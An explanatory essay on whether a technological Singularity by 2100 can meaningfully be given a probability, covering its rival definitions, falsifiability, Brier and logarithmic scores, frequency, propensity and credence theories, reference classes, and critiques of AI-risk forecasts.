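# Can the Singularity Be Given a Probability? Single Events, Falsifiability and the Forecasting of Revolutions

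## The dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence or economic growth accelerates so much that human affairs change beyond recognition. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him in which accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Mathematicians, novelists, economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it will happen, and many have put dates or odds on it.

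The odds have drawn an objection of their own. Take the sentence "there is a 20% chance of a Singularity by 2100". Critics say that nobody can measure the chance of something that would happen only once, and that no observation could refute the claim. Defenders answer that each election, war or revolution also happens only once, that people forecast them all the time, and that anyone can score those forecasts afterwards. The argument tends to run together three questions:

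- Does a probability for one particular event (a single-case probability) mean anything? Nobody can rerun the century a thousand times and count Singularities. One common answer is that the 20% is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, though philosophers have several rival theories of what a probability is.
- If the number means something, what justifies 20% rather than 2% or 60%?
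- Can anyone test it? What could people observe, by 2100 or earlier, that would count for or against the forecast?

A probability can be meaningful, justified or checkable without being all three. If someone gives a horse a 20% chance of winning because she likes its name, her credence is meaningful but unjustified, and a bookmaker can still score it after the race. If someone drops a fair die into the sea, she has an excellent justification for giving a one-in-six chance that it landed on four, but she will never find out whether it did.

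### What people mean by "Singularity"

Before anyone can give a Singularity a 20% probability, they have to say what would count as one, and the literature uses the term inconsistently. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings in use. One is progress that becomes literally infinite in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He complained that readers still take the word in that mathematical sense and dismiss the subject as unphysical. Four versions matter most here.

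The earliest detailed version of the singularity is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also gave a probability, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

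Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, moved the emphasis to what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The trigger is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

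The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a Singularity around 2045, bases his version on accelerating change. In Sandberg's account of the argument, people use the methods from each stage of technology to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. When one approach, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it and exponential growth continues.

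In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long eras of steady growth separated by abrupt jumps, and a Singularity as another such jump. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and about every 900 years under farming. Since the industrial revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. If the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson puts the new doubling time at a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by his factors gives about three weeks to three months.

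Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the first three of these versions into schools and observed that their modest claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend smoothly to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who says that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds. They also contradict Good, on whose account progress should depart from the old trend once machines do the designing.

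The probability of a Singularity can depend heavily on how the word is defined. Walsh, an AI researcher, predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. In the same article he called a Singularity improbable, because he reserves the word for runaway exponential growth in intelligence. Under Vinge's definition, he would appear to expect one.

### Which versions an observer could check

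Hanson's version is the easiest to check because economists already estimate world output every year. In 2101, they could tell whether the forecast "world output will double within a single year at some point before 2100" had come true. Hanson concedes that his theory is less testable than one in physics, and estimates for the distant past are rough, but economists would still notice if output doubled within months.

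Kurzweil's curves also track measurable things, such as the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, but they have no threshold. Walsh contrasts the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 − t) with the exponential curve 2^t. The hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises with its size, and it goes to infinity at t = 1, which gives it a special date. The exponential curve has a finite slope everywhere and looks the same at every point once rescaled, so anyone who wants to call one year on it "the Singularity" needs a further criterion.

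Only part of Good's version is easy to observe. People could see whether machines do most of the work of designing their successors, and whether the gap between generations shrinks. The explosion itself is harder to observe because measuring it requires a scale of intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad states the hypothesis about as carefully as anyone has, though he thinks it is false. He says it claims that some quantity (here, the general intelligence of self-improving machines) grows at an accelerating rate until it brings about a discontinuity in human history. He collects the thresholds that advocates have proposed. Two of them ask for 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, while the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad also shows how fast the growth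 would have to be. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, whereas in a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured in some agreed unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so two honest observers using different scales could watch the same machines and disagree about whether an explosion had taken place. He and Thorstad both grant for the sake of argument that a sensible measure exists, but someone who wants to settle a bet on Good's version needs an actual measure.

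Vinge's version is the hardest to check, because a limit to prediction depends on the forecasters as well as on the world. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof of a related limit. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But the proof covers only specific actions. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also reports replies to Vinge from Bostrom, who expects a superintelligence to colonise space whatever else it does, and from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who would use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Vinge's limit applies to what happens after greater-than-human intelligence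 arrives, so it does not prevent a forecast of whether that will happen by 2100.

Vinge described what we would observe, and roughly when, if there were to be no Singularity. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, computers in 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

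The vagueness matters when people claim that the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. By Hanson's definition they are wrong so far, because world output is not doubling every few months. By Kurzweil's or Vinge's, it is hard to say what evidence would show whether they are right.

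### How the question reached the universities

For decades the Singularity was discussed mostly outside academic journals. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes how that changed. The computer scientist Amnon Eden and his collaborators found that by 2009 they could not evaluate the criticisms, because it was unclear which claims the critics were attacking. They organised a track at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and again in Munich in October 2010. They then invited advocates and opponents to contribute to a common volume, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012).

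The editors followed essays with a short rebuttal by a known critic. Hanson, for instance, answered an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. The editors also gave the last part of the book to opponents, several of whom treated the Singularity as a religious idea presented in technical language. The physicist Eric Chaisson instead accepted both acceleration and superintelligence and denied only that they amount to a break in history. According to Eden, careful accounts of the Singularity all combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Hanson's account fits this summary poorly, because it requires only machines that are as good as people at most mental tasks.

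Eden also reports that critics generally dismissed the claims as speculative and empirically unsound, "if not pseudo-scientific". His account of the critics is not neutral, because he helped organise the debate and wrote to defend its legitimacy. But the charge is common, and it depends on a particular idea of what science is.

### Falsifiability, base rates and scores

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as the mark of a scientific statement. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, even if no one ever finds one. "Somewhere there is a black swan" is not falsifiable, because no number of white swans rules out a black one somewhere else. Popper considered unfalsifiable statements unscientific but not necessarily meaningless, so objecting that the 20% figure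 can't be tested doesn't show that it has no meaning.

The claim "world output will one day double within a year" cannot be falsified, because the doubling could always come later. Adding a deadline, as in "world output will double within a year before 2100", makes the claim falsifiable. Putting "there is a 20% chance that" in front makes it unfalsifiable again, because neither outcome contradicts a 20% chance.

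To justify such a number, people often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one in question. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. Suppose a friend opens a restaurant in a town where 30 of the last 100 new restaurants closed within a year. The base rate for the town is 30%. If 8 of the last 12 restaurants on her street closed within a year, the base rate for the street is 67%, and she can't tell from these figures which class to use.

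Hanson's growth eras raise the same difficulty. By his count, output or population doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. It has doubled ten times under industry, so by the standard of those two eras the next jump is already overdue. He also considers a much older era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. By that standard, the next jump comes around 2075.

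Testing a forecaster usually starts with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of the 100 days to which she gave a 20% chance of rain. A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

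Scores pick up more than calibration does, and two of them are standard. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not. Over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. The logarithmic score of a single forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

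Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. The table scores the 20% forecast under both outcomes, with two other forecasts for comparison.

| Forecast of a Singularity by 2100 | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

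Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the credence she holds. Suppose hers is 20%. If she reports it, she expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 10% or 30% instead, she expects 0.17.

The two rules differ most in how they penalise confident mistakes. A sceptic who says 0% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but finite, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. This matters here because many sceptics would like to give the Singularity a probability very close to zero.

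If 2100 passes without a Singularity, the 1% forecaster will score better than the 20% forecaster on both rules, but this is weak evidence about which of them had the better number. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% every day. A forecaster who always says 1% will beat one who always says 20% on four days out of five. The 20% forecaster comes out ahead only over many days, as their average Brier scores settle near 0.16 for the 20% forecaster and 0.20 for the 1% forecaster, and a forecast of the Singularity by 2100 yields a single score.

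## Philosophical argument: can an event that happens once have a probability?

Whether a 20% chance of a Singularity by 2100 means anything depends on what a probability is. Philosophers have mainly taken probabilities to be frequencies, physical tendencies or degrees of belief.

### Frequencies

The mathematician Richard von Mises set out the strictest frequency theory in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, first published in German in 1928. Using dice games as his model, he defined probability only for a "collective", an endless sequence of similar trials with two properties. First, the share of each result settles towards a fixed limit, as the share of sixes does when someone keeps throwing a fair die. Second, no gambling system works. A gambler who bets only on throws that follow two sixes in a row will still find that one in six of those throws is a six. The probability of a six is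 the limit, 1/6, and it belongs to the sequence, not to any one throw. Broad's *Critical Notice* (1937) explains that probability in this sense has meaning only in reference to collectives.

Von Mises applied this to people as well as dice. An insurer can estimate a probability of death for a large group of healthy 40-year-old men by counting how many die before they turn 41. But von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to a single person, "has no meaning ...", however much a doctor knows about that person's health. The same person belongs to many groups (40-year-olds, smokers, miners), and each has its own death rate.

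In a 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises also refused to give a probability that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth. Napoleon's existence is an isolated fact that von Mises could not place in any sequence of uniform, repeated observations.

Likewise, a Singularity by 2100 has no probability on this theory, because there is only one twenty-first century. If we count actual cases instead of imagining an endless sequence, the frequency in a single trial can only be 0 or 1, so the 20% forecast would be wrong whatever happened. We could instead imagine a million planets with civilisations like ours and ask how many would have a Singularity. But the philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, doubts that there is always, or ever, a fact about what such imaginary frequencies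 would be.

A critic who uses the frequency theory to deny the Singularity a probability must also deny one to many other events. Hájek lists several that nobody could repeat, including the 2020 presidential election and Kennedy's assassination, and most people think it makes sense to give at least some of them a probability. He adds that von Mises's collectives are infinite, so on von Mises's theory "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either. Von Mises defended this idealisation by pointing out that geometry uses infinite straight lines, although every real line is finite. That seems a fair defence of the insurer, who has a long real sequence to idealise, but a forecaster of the Singularity has no such sequence.

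Von Mises also made a weaker claim than the critics need. He compared "probability" to "energy", which physicists define precisely and everyone else uses loosely, without either group being wrong. He would not apply his mathematical theory to the question of whether Napoleon existed, but he didn't say that the evidence for Napoleon's existence was no better than the evidence against it. If the frequency theory is right, the 20% is not a frequency that anyone has measured, but it could still be something else.

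### Propensities

Karl Popper wanted a theory of probability that covered single cases. Physicists say that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and they seem to mean that individual atom. In 1957 Popper proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce a result. He attached the propensity to the whole set-up rather than to the object. A loaded die lands on its favoured face less often when gravity is weak, so the bias can't be a property of the die alone.

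A radium atom decays only once, but physicists can learn its propensity to decay because there are trillions of other radium atoms in the same condition. The conditions that might produce a Singularity include the present state of chip factories, research laboratories, governments and wars, a combination that has never occurred before and won't occur again.

Whether a Singularity has a propensity at all depends on which version of the theory one takes. The philosopher Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, sorted the versions into two kinds and defended the first:

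- In a long-run theory, a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and shows itself in the frequencies they produce. A Singularity gets no propensity from its exact circumstances, because they are not repeatable. A looser description, such as "an industrial civilisation with computers", could in principle apply to many cases, but we know of only one.
- In a single-case theory, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Popper came round to this view. In *A World of Propensities* (1990), he wrote that past situations don't determine the future but "determine changing propensities" that influence it. Defenders of the single-case theory apply it to unique historical events such as the start of the Second World War. A Singularity by 2100 would then have a propensity today, and perhaps a different one next year if a war destroyed the main chip factories.

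A historical event can have a propensity if the single-case theory is right, but nobody can find out what it is. Suppose two historians agree on every known fact about June 1914. One says the propensity for a general war by September was 0.3, and the other says 0.9. War broke out, which is compatible with both numbers, and neither historian can repeat the summer to test them. Gillies objected to single-case propensities on these grounds, calling statements about them "metaphysical rather than scientific".

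Jacob Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that the theory is circular. Popper explains probabilities as propensities, but nobody can say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probabilities. Defining a 20% propensity as a tendency to produce a result with a probability of 20% doesn't explain what the 20% means.

David Lewis offered another way to get an objective chance without repetition. He defined chances as the probabilities in the true theory of the world that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. A simple law that covers common atoms could also give a chance of decay to an atom of a very rare kind, even if that kind of decay happens only once. Similarly, a Singularity could have a chance if a simple law covered accelerations in economic growth generally. The closest candidates are the growth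 curves that some researchers fit to world history, but nobody has shown that they are good enough to count as such a law.

Forecasters rarely mean to report a propensity. Once a tossed coin has landed and someone has covered it, it no longer has a tendency to land either way, but people still say there is a 50% chance of heads. Likewise, if the laws of physics have already settled whether there will be a Singularity, its propensity is 0 or 1, but a person who doesn't know which can still be 20% confident that it will happen.

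### Credences and the Dutch book

The third theory treats a probability as that confidence, which it calls a credence. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured credence by the bets a person would accept. In de Finetti's definition, your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If you would either buy or sell for £20 a ticket that pays £100 if the Singularity happens by 2100, your credence is 0.2. This definition does not require the event to be repeatable.

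A single credence can be any number from 0 to 1, but a person's credences must be consistent with one another. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.3 that a Singularity will happen by 2100 and 0.8 that it won't. She therefore considers £30 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens, and £80 a fair price for one that pays £100 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays £110 and gets back only £100 whatever happens.

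| Ticket | She pays | She receives if a Singularity happens | She receives if none happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if a Singularity happens by 2100 | £30 | £100 | £0 |
| £100 if none happens by 2100 | £80 | £0 | £100 |
| Both together | £110 | £100 | £100 |

She loses £10 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for £90 and collect £100. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

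The general theorem says that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that no one can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the rules. Without this result, the theorem would be a weak argument for obeying the rules, because people who obeyed them might be open to a Dutch book too. Philosophers call credences that obey the rules coherent.

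The woman could avoid losing money by refusing to bet, but in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting. The Brier scores of her two credences add up to 1.13 if there is a Singularity and 0.13 if there isn't. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have scored 1.125 and 0.125. Both totals are lower, so these credences are closer to the truth whatever happens. Joyce proved that something similar is true of every incoherent set of credences.

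Coherence rules out very little. A person can coherently hold credences of 0.001 in a Singularity and 0.999 in none, or 0.99 and 0.01. Hájek points out that you could be certain that one particular sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. De Finetti required only coherence and a rule for revising credences on new evidence.

Ramsey asked what degree of belief would be best for someone who habitually concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome. He answered that it should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. This works well for toadstools because there are plenty of them. For a Singularity, someone first has to decide which class of events to use for the proportion.

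### Bets that never pay out

Betting is also an awkward way to measure credences about the end of the world. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but if he had won, he could not have spent it. Similarly, a ticket that pays £100 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to its owner whether or not that happens. A sensible person would pay nothing for it even if she thought extinction almost certain, so inferring her credence from the price would wrongly give zero.

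A transformed economy distorts the price less. Suppose a woman's credence in a Singularity is 0.3, but she expects machines to make everyone so rich afterwards that a pound will matter to her only a tenth as much as it does now. Winning £100 on the ticket would then be worth as much to her as £10 today, so she will pay only £3 for it, and her credence will look like 3%.

She could take the money first instead. A sceptic gives her £70 now, and she owes him £100 in 2100 if there has been no Singularity. Ignoring interest, £70 is the fair price if she is 70% confident that she will have to pay. She would have to pay only in a world where money still matters. But most of today's adults will be dead by 2100, so the method works better for nearer dates.

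Ramsey knew that offering someone a bet could change the opinion it was meant to measure, though he thought the method "fundamentally sound". Later philosophers repaired it by measuring prizes by their value to the bettor instead of in money, or by asking which odds she considers fair whether or not she bets. These repairs are reasonable, and they show that a credence about extinction can be meaningful even if no bet on it could be settled. But they also require us to rely on what people say their opinions are, because those people may have no bet to lose.

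### Hájek's argument about reference classes

Critics often say that the Singularity can't have a probability because it has no proper reference class. Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that this problem isn't limited to frequentism. His standard example is his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate presumably differs among these classes. A frequentist can give him a probability relative to each class, but no single probability that is independent of class.

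The other theories involve the same choice under different names. Someone who calculates probabilities by counting equally possible cases has to decide how to divide up the cases. Someone who thinks of probability as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis has to decide which evidence to include. Someone who believes in propensities has to decide how fully to describe the set-up, because a coin's propensity to land heads may be 1/2 if the description is "a person tosses it" and close to 1 if it is "a machine tosses it with exactly this force and from this height".

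A follower of de Finetti might seem to avoid the reference class problem, because for her a probability is just her own degree of belief, but her theory then gives her no guidance about what to believe. Hájek calls theories that avoid the problem in this way "no-theory theories". If she adds the sensible rule that credences should match known frequencies, she again has to choose which frequencies to use.

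Hájek himself proposes that we stop looking for an unconditional probability. He argues that the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another, so his chance of living to 80 given that he doesn't smoke and his chance given that he is a professor are both good probabilities, with nothing missing. He admits that this doesn't tell him which to use when he buys a pension.

If Hájek is right, the lack of a single correct reference class can't show that a probability for the Singularity is meaningless, since the same argument would make an individual's life expectancy meaningless too. But the choice of class matters more for the Singularity than it does in insurance. An insurer can choose among many classes with thousands of members each, and the sensible choices often give similar answers, while a forecaster of the Singularity has only a few small classes that give very different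 answers, as Hanson's growth eras do.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes another advantage the insurer has. When someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, purely statistical methods can limit the damage from the choice of reference class, even though they can't settle the right probability for any one individual. Someone forecasting the Singularity lacks this advantage because it is a single case.

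### Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for events that don't repeat in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using examples such as a Mars landing before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI. He argues that everyone agrees a space agency's expert may say "we probably won't reach Mars by 2050". She may also want to distinguish "very unlikely" from "extraordinarily unlikely", since reaching Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely but reaching the Andromeda Galaxy by then is even less likely. If she keeps adding phrases, she ends up with something like a vaguer percentage scale. Saying "5%" means her listeners don't have to ask as many follow-up questions.

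This is a good reason to let people use numbers, but it doesn't show that any of the numbers are right, since someone who has never thought about Mars can say "5%" as clearly as an expert.

Alexander next considers the complaint that a percentage pretends to more knowledge than the speaker has. He describes three coins:

- The first is a fair coin.
- The second is a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side.
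- The third may not be a coin at all. It could be a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Alexander has sorted its outcomes into two bins and arbitrarily labelled one of them "heads", and he won't tell you which.

The chance of heads is 50% in each case, even though you know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much you know about them. He compares a probability to the word "no", which correctly answers both "do vaccines cause autism?" and "does drinking monkey blood cause autism?", although scientists have studied only the first question. You can ask someone separately how much evidence they have.

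He is right that one number needn't carry both kinds of information, but the difference matters when new evidence comes in. If each of the first two coins lands heads ten times in a row, you should still give the fair coin a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. For the second coin, if you began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%. Two people can likewise both give a Singularity 20% and react very differently to the same news, and a listener who hears only "20%" can't tell how either of them would react.

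The third step is the strongest. Alexander imagines Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very good record, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. He says such a number comes from a well-calibrated team, is close to what other good forecasters would estimate, and changes with the news. He adds that an oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that the number isn't *really* a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" but asks that people treat it exactly like a probability.

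The argument rests on forecasters' results in contests. It also brings back frequencies in a way that even von Mises might have tolerated. The impeachment happens only once, but its forecast belongs to a long series, and the 17% is the frequency with which events happen when Samotsvety gives them 17%.

That helps with the Singularity only if the forecast belongs in the same series. A team could be well calibrated on questions about the next year of politics and badly calibrated on questions about AI in 2100. Nobody can check the second group yet, so choosing between the two classes is the reference class problem again. An oil trader can't learn from experience whether a number for 2100 is useful, either. Forecasters can agree on a probability for the Singularity and revise it in response to news, but so far it can't have the other properties that Alexander lists. A forecast can have both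 of these properties and still be badly wrong. So "shmrobability" is a much better reply to someone who says that the number has no meaning than to someone who doubts that the number is right.

Alexander also answers the complaint that AI researchers use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Alexander treats that figure as a report of what Bengio believes, like the statement that climatologists believe in global warming, and not as an argument. Anyone who wants the argument can read what Bengio has written.

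### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

The last objection Alexander considers is that people know too little about AI to give any number. He replies that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Most people find that absurd, and Alexander says this is because they do know some things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

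Someone who claims to know nothing about when the Singularity will happen might follow the rule and give it a 50% chance of coming in the 2030s, 50% in the 2040s and 50% in the 2050s. She would then pay £150 for three £100 tickets, one on each decade. At most one can win, so she is certain to lose money, which makes the bets a Dutch book. She could avoid this by giving 25% to each of the three decades and 25% to "some other time or never". But she has no reason to divide the period into decades rather than half-decades. With half-decades she would have seven possibilities, and the chance of a Singularity between 2030 and 2059 would rise from 75% to 86%, although she had learned nothing.

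The same problem arises with quantities. In Bas van Fraassen's version of an old paradox, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides under six inches. If every face area is equally likely, a quarter do, and if every volume is equally likely, an eighth do.

The cube example also works with world output. Suppose you know only that output, when growing fastest before 2100, will take between 1 and 15 years to double. If you treat every doubling time in that range as equally likely, the chance that it will be under 8 years is 50%. But you could equally well measure growth in doublings per year, which gives a range from 1/15 to 1. If you treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under 8 years is 94%.

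Alexander could answer that anyone who knows that the three decades exclude one another already knows something, so the rule doesn't apply to her. That would save the rule, but it would then apply to hardly any real question. The rule works for his third coin because he hid which outcome he had labelled "heads", so you would have no reason to change your answer if he swapped the labels. Nobody who asks about the Singularity is in that position, because everyone knows which answer is "Singularity" and which is "no Singularity". Alexander's defence doesn't depend on the rule, since his other arguments are for people who know a little.

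### Ranges instead of points

Some philosophers accept credences but deny that each has to be a single number. They think a person with little evidence should have an imprecise probability, such as 5% to 40%. She might have a growth model that gives 40% and a base rate that gives 5%, with no good reason to prefer either. With that range, she will pay up to £5 for a ticket that pays £100 if the Singularity happens, and she will sell one for £40 or more. At prices in between, she will do neither.

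The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes raised doubts of this kind in 1921. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure by grouping similar cases, from uncertainty, which they can't. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer forms an estimate and acts on it, but his situation is too unusual for anyone to tabulate enough similar cases.

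Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't even rank some of them. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. In a 1937 article he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time and the prospect of a European war.

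Imprecise probabilities are a compromise between these doubts and a single figure such as 20%. They let someone say that a Singularity is less likely than not without claiming to know whether the probability is 10% or 30%. Someone who knows nothing could also use a range from 0 to 1 instead of Alexander's 50%, but she could then never learn from evidence. Suppose she sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a Singularity is coming as if it isn't. That raises a credence of 1% to about 9% and one of 0.01% to about 0.1%. Her range contains credences as close to zero as you like, so after the evidence it still runs from 0 to 1. To learn, she has to start with a narrower range, and then someone can ask why she chose those endpoints.

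The main objection, though, concerns decisions, and Adam Elga made it in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone offers the woman with the range of 5% to 40% a bet that wins her £30 if there is no Singularity and loses her £100 if there is one. She may refuse, because at 40% it is a bad bet. She is then offered a second bet, which wins her £110 if there is a Singularity and loses her £20 if there isn't. She may refuse that too, because at 5% it is a bad bet. But if she had accepted both, she would have gained £10 whatever happened. Nobody with a single credence would turn down both, since the first is a good bet for anyone below 23% and the second for anyone above 15%.

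Defenders can reply that a woman who knows both bets are coming should accept them as a package. But her answer to the second bet then depends on whether she accepted the first, even though the first doesn't affect what the second pays. Others would let her pick a number from her range whenever she has to choose. If she picks 20%, she will act like someone whose credence is 20%. Still, a listener who hears "5% to 40%" learns that her methods disagree by a factor of eight, which he would not learn from "20%".

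## Philosophical argument: is any particular number justified?

A forecaster can know what she means by "a 20% chance of a Singularity by 2100" and still have no good reason to say 20% rather than 2%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability, but they think nobody has justified a particular figure well enough for a government to act on it.

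Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than others who make or use forecasts. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because readers are free to ignore them. If a government stops a company from releasing an AI model because of a forecast, it should be able to explain the forecast to the company. They don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions, but their reasons for distrusting the numbers still matter to anyone deciding what to believe.

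### Past cases, theories and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or relying on her own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare him with, which is accurate enough for their business. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents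 that killed many people. They argue that none of these tells us whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

They admit that this is a difference of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Hájek's argument that everyone has a reference class problem therefore does little to weaken their case. The insurer has the problem too, but it throws his estimate off by only perhaps a fifth.

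A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have observed. Then they use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. If impacts of that energy happened once in a million years on average, the chance of one in the next century would be about 1 in 10,000.

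Researchers can calculate the probability of a large asteroid impact because the same physical process produces small and large impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, or knows whether the process behind this year's improvements would also produce a Singularity. Several researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need about as much as the brain, and then estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids.

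Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that she still needs evidence, and that appealing to judgement only excuses her from showing it. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and trained forecasters gave estimates that differed by orders of magnitude, and their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone could offer. A good record on other subjects doesn't help either. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections if she announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that it would be practically impossible to tell from a forecaster's record whether she habitually exaggerates very rare risks.

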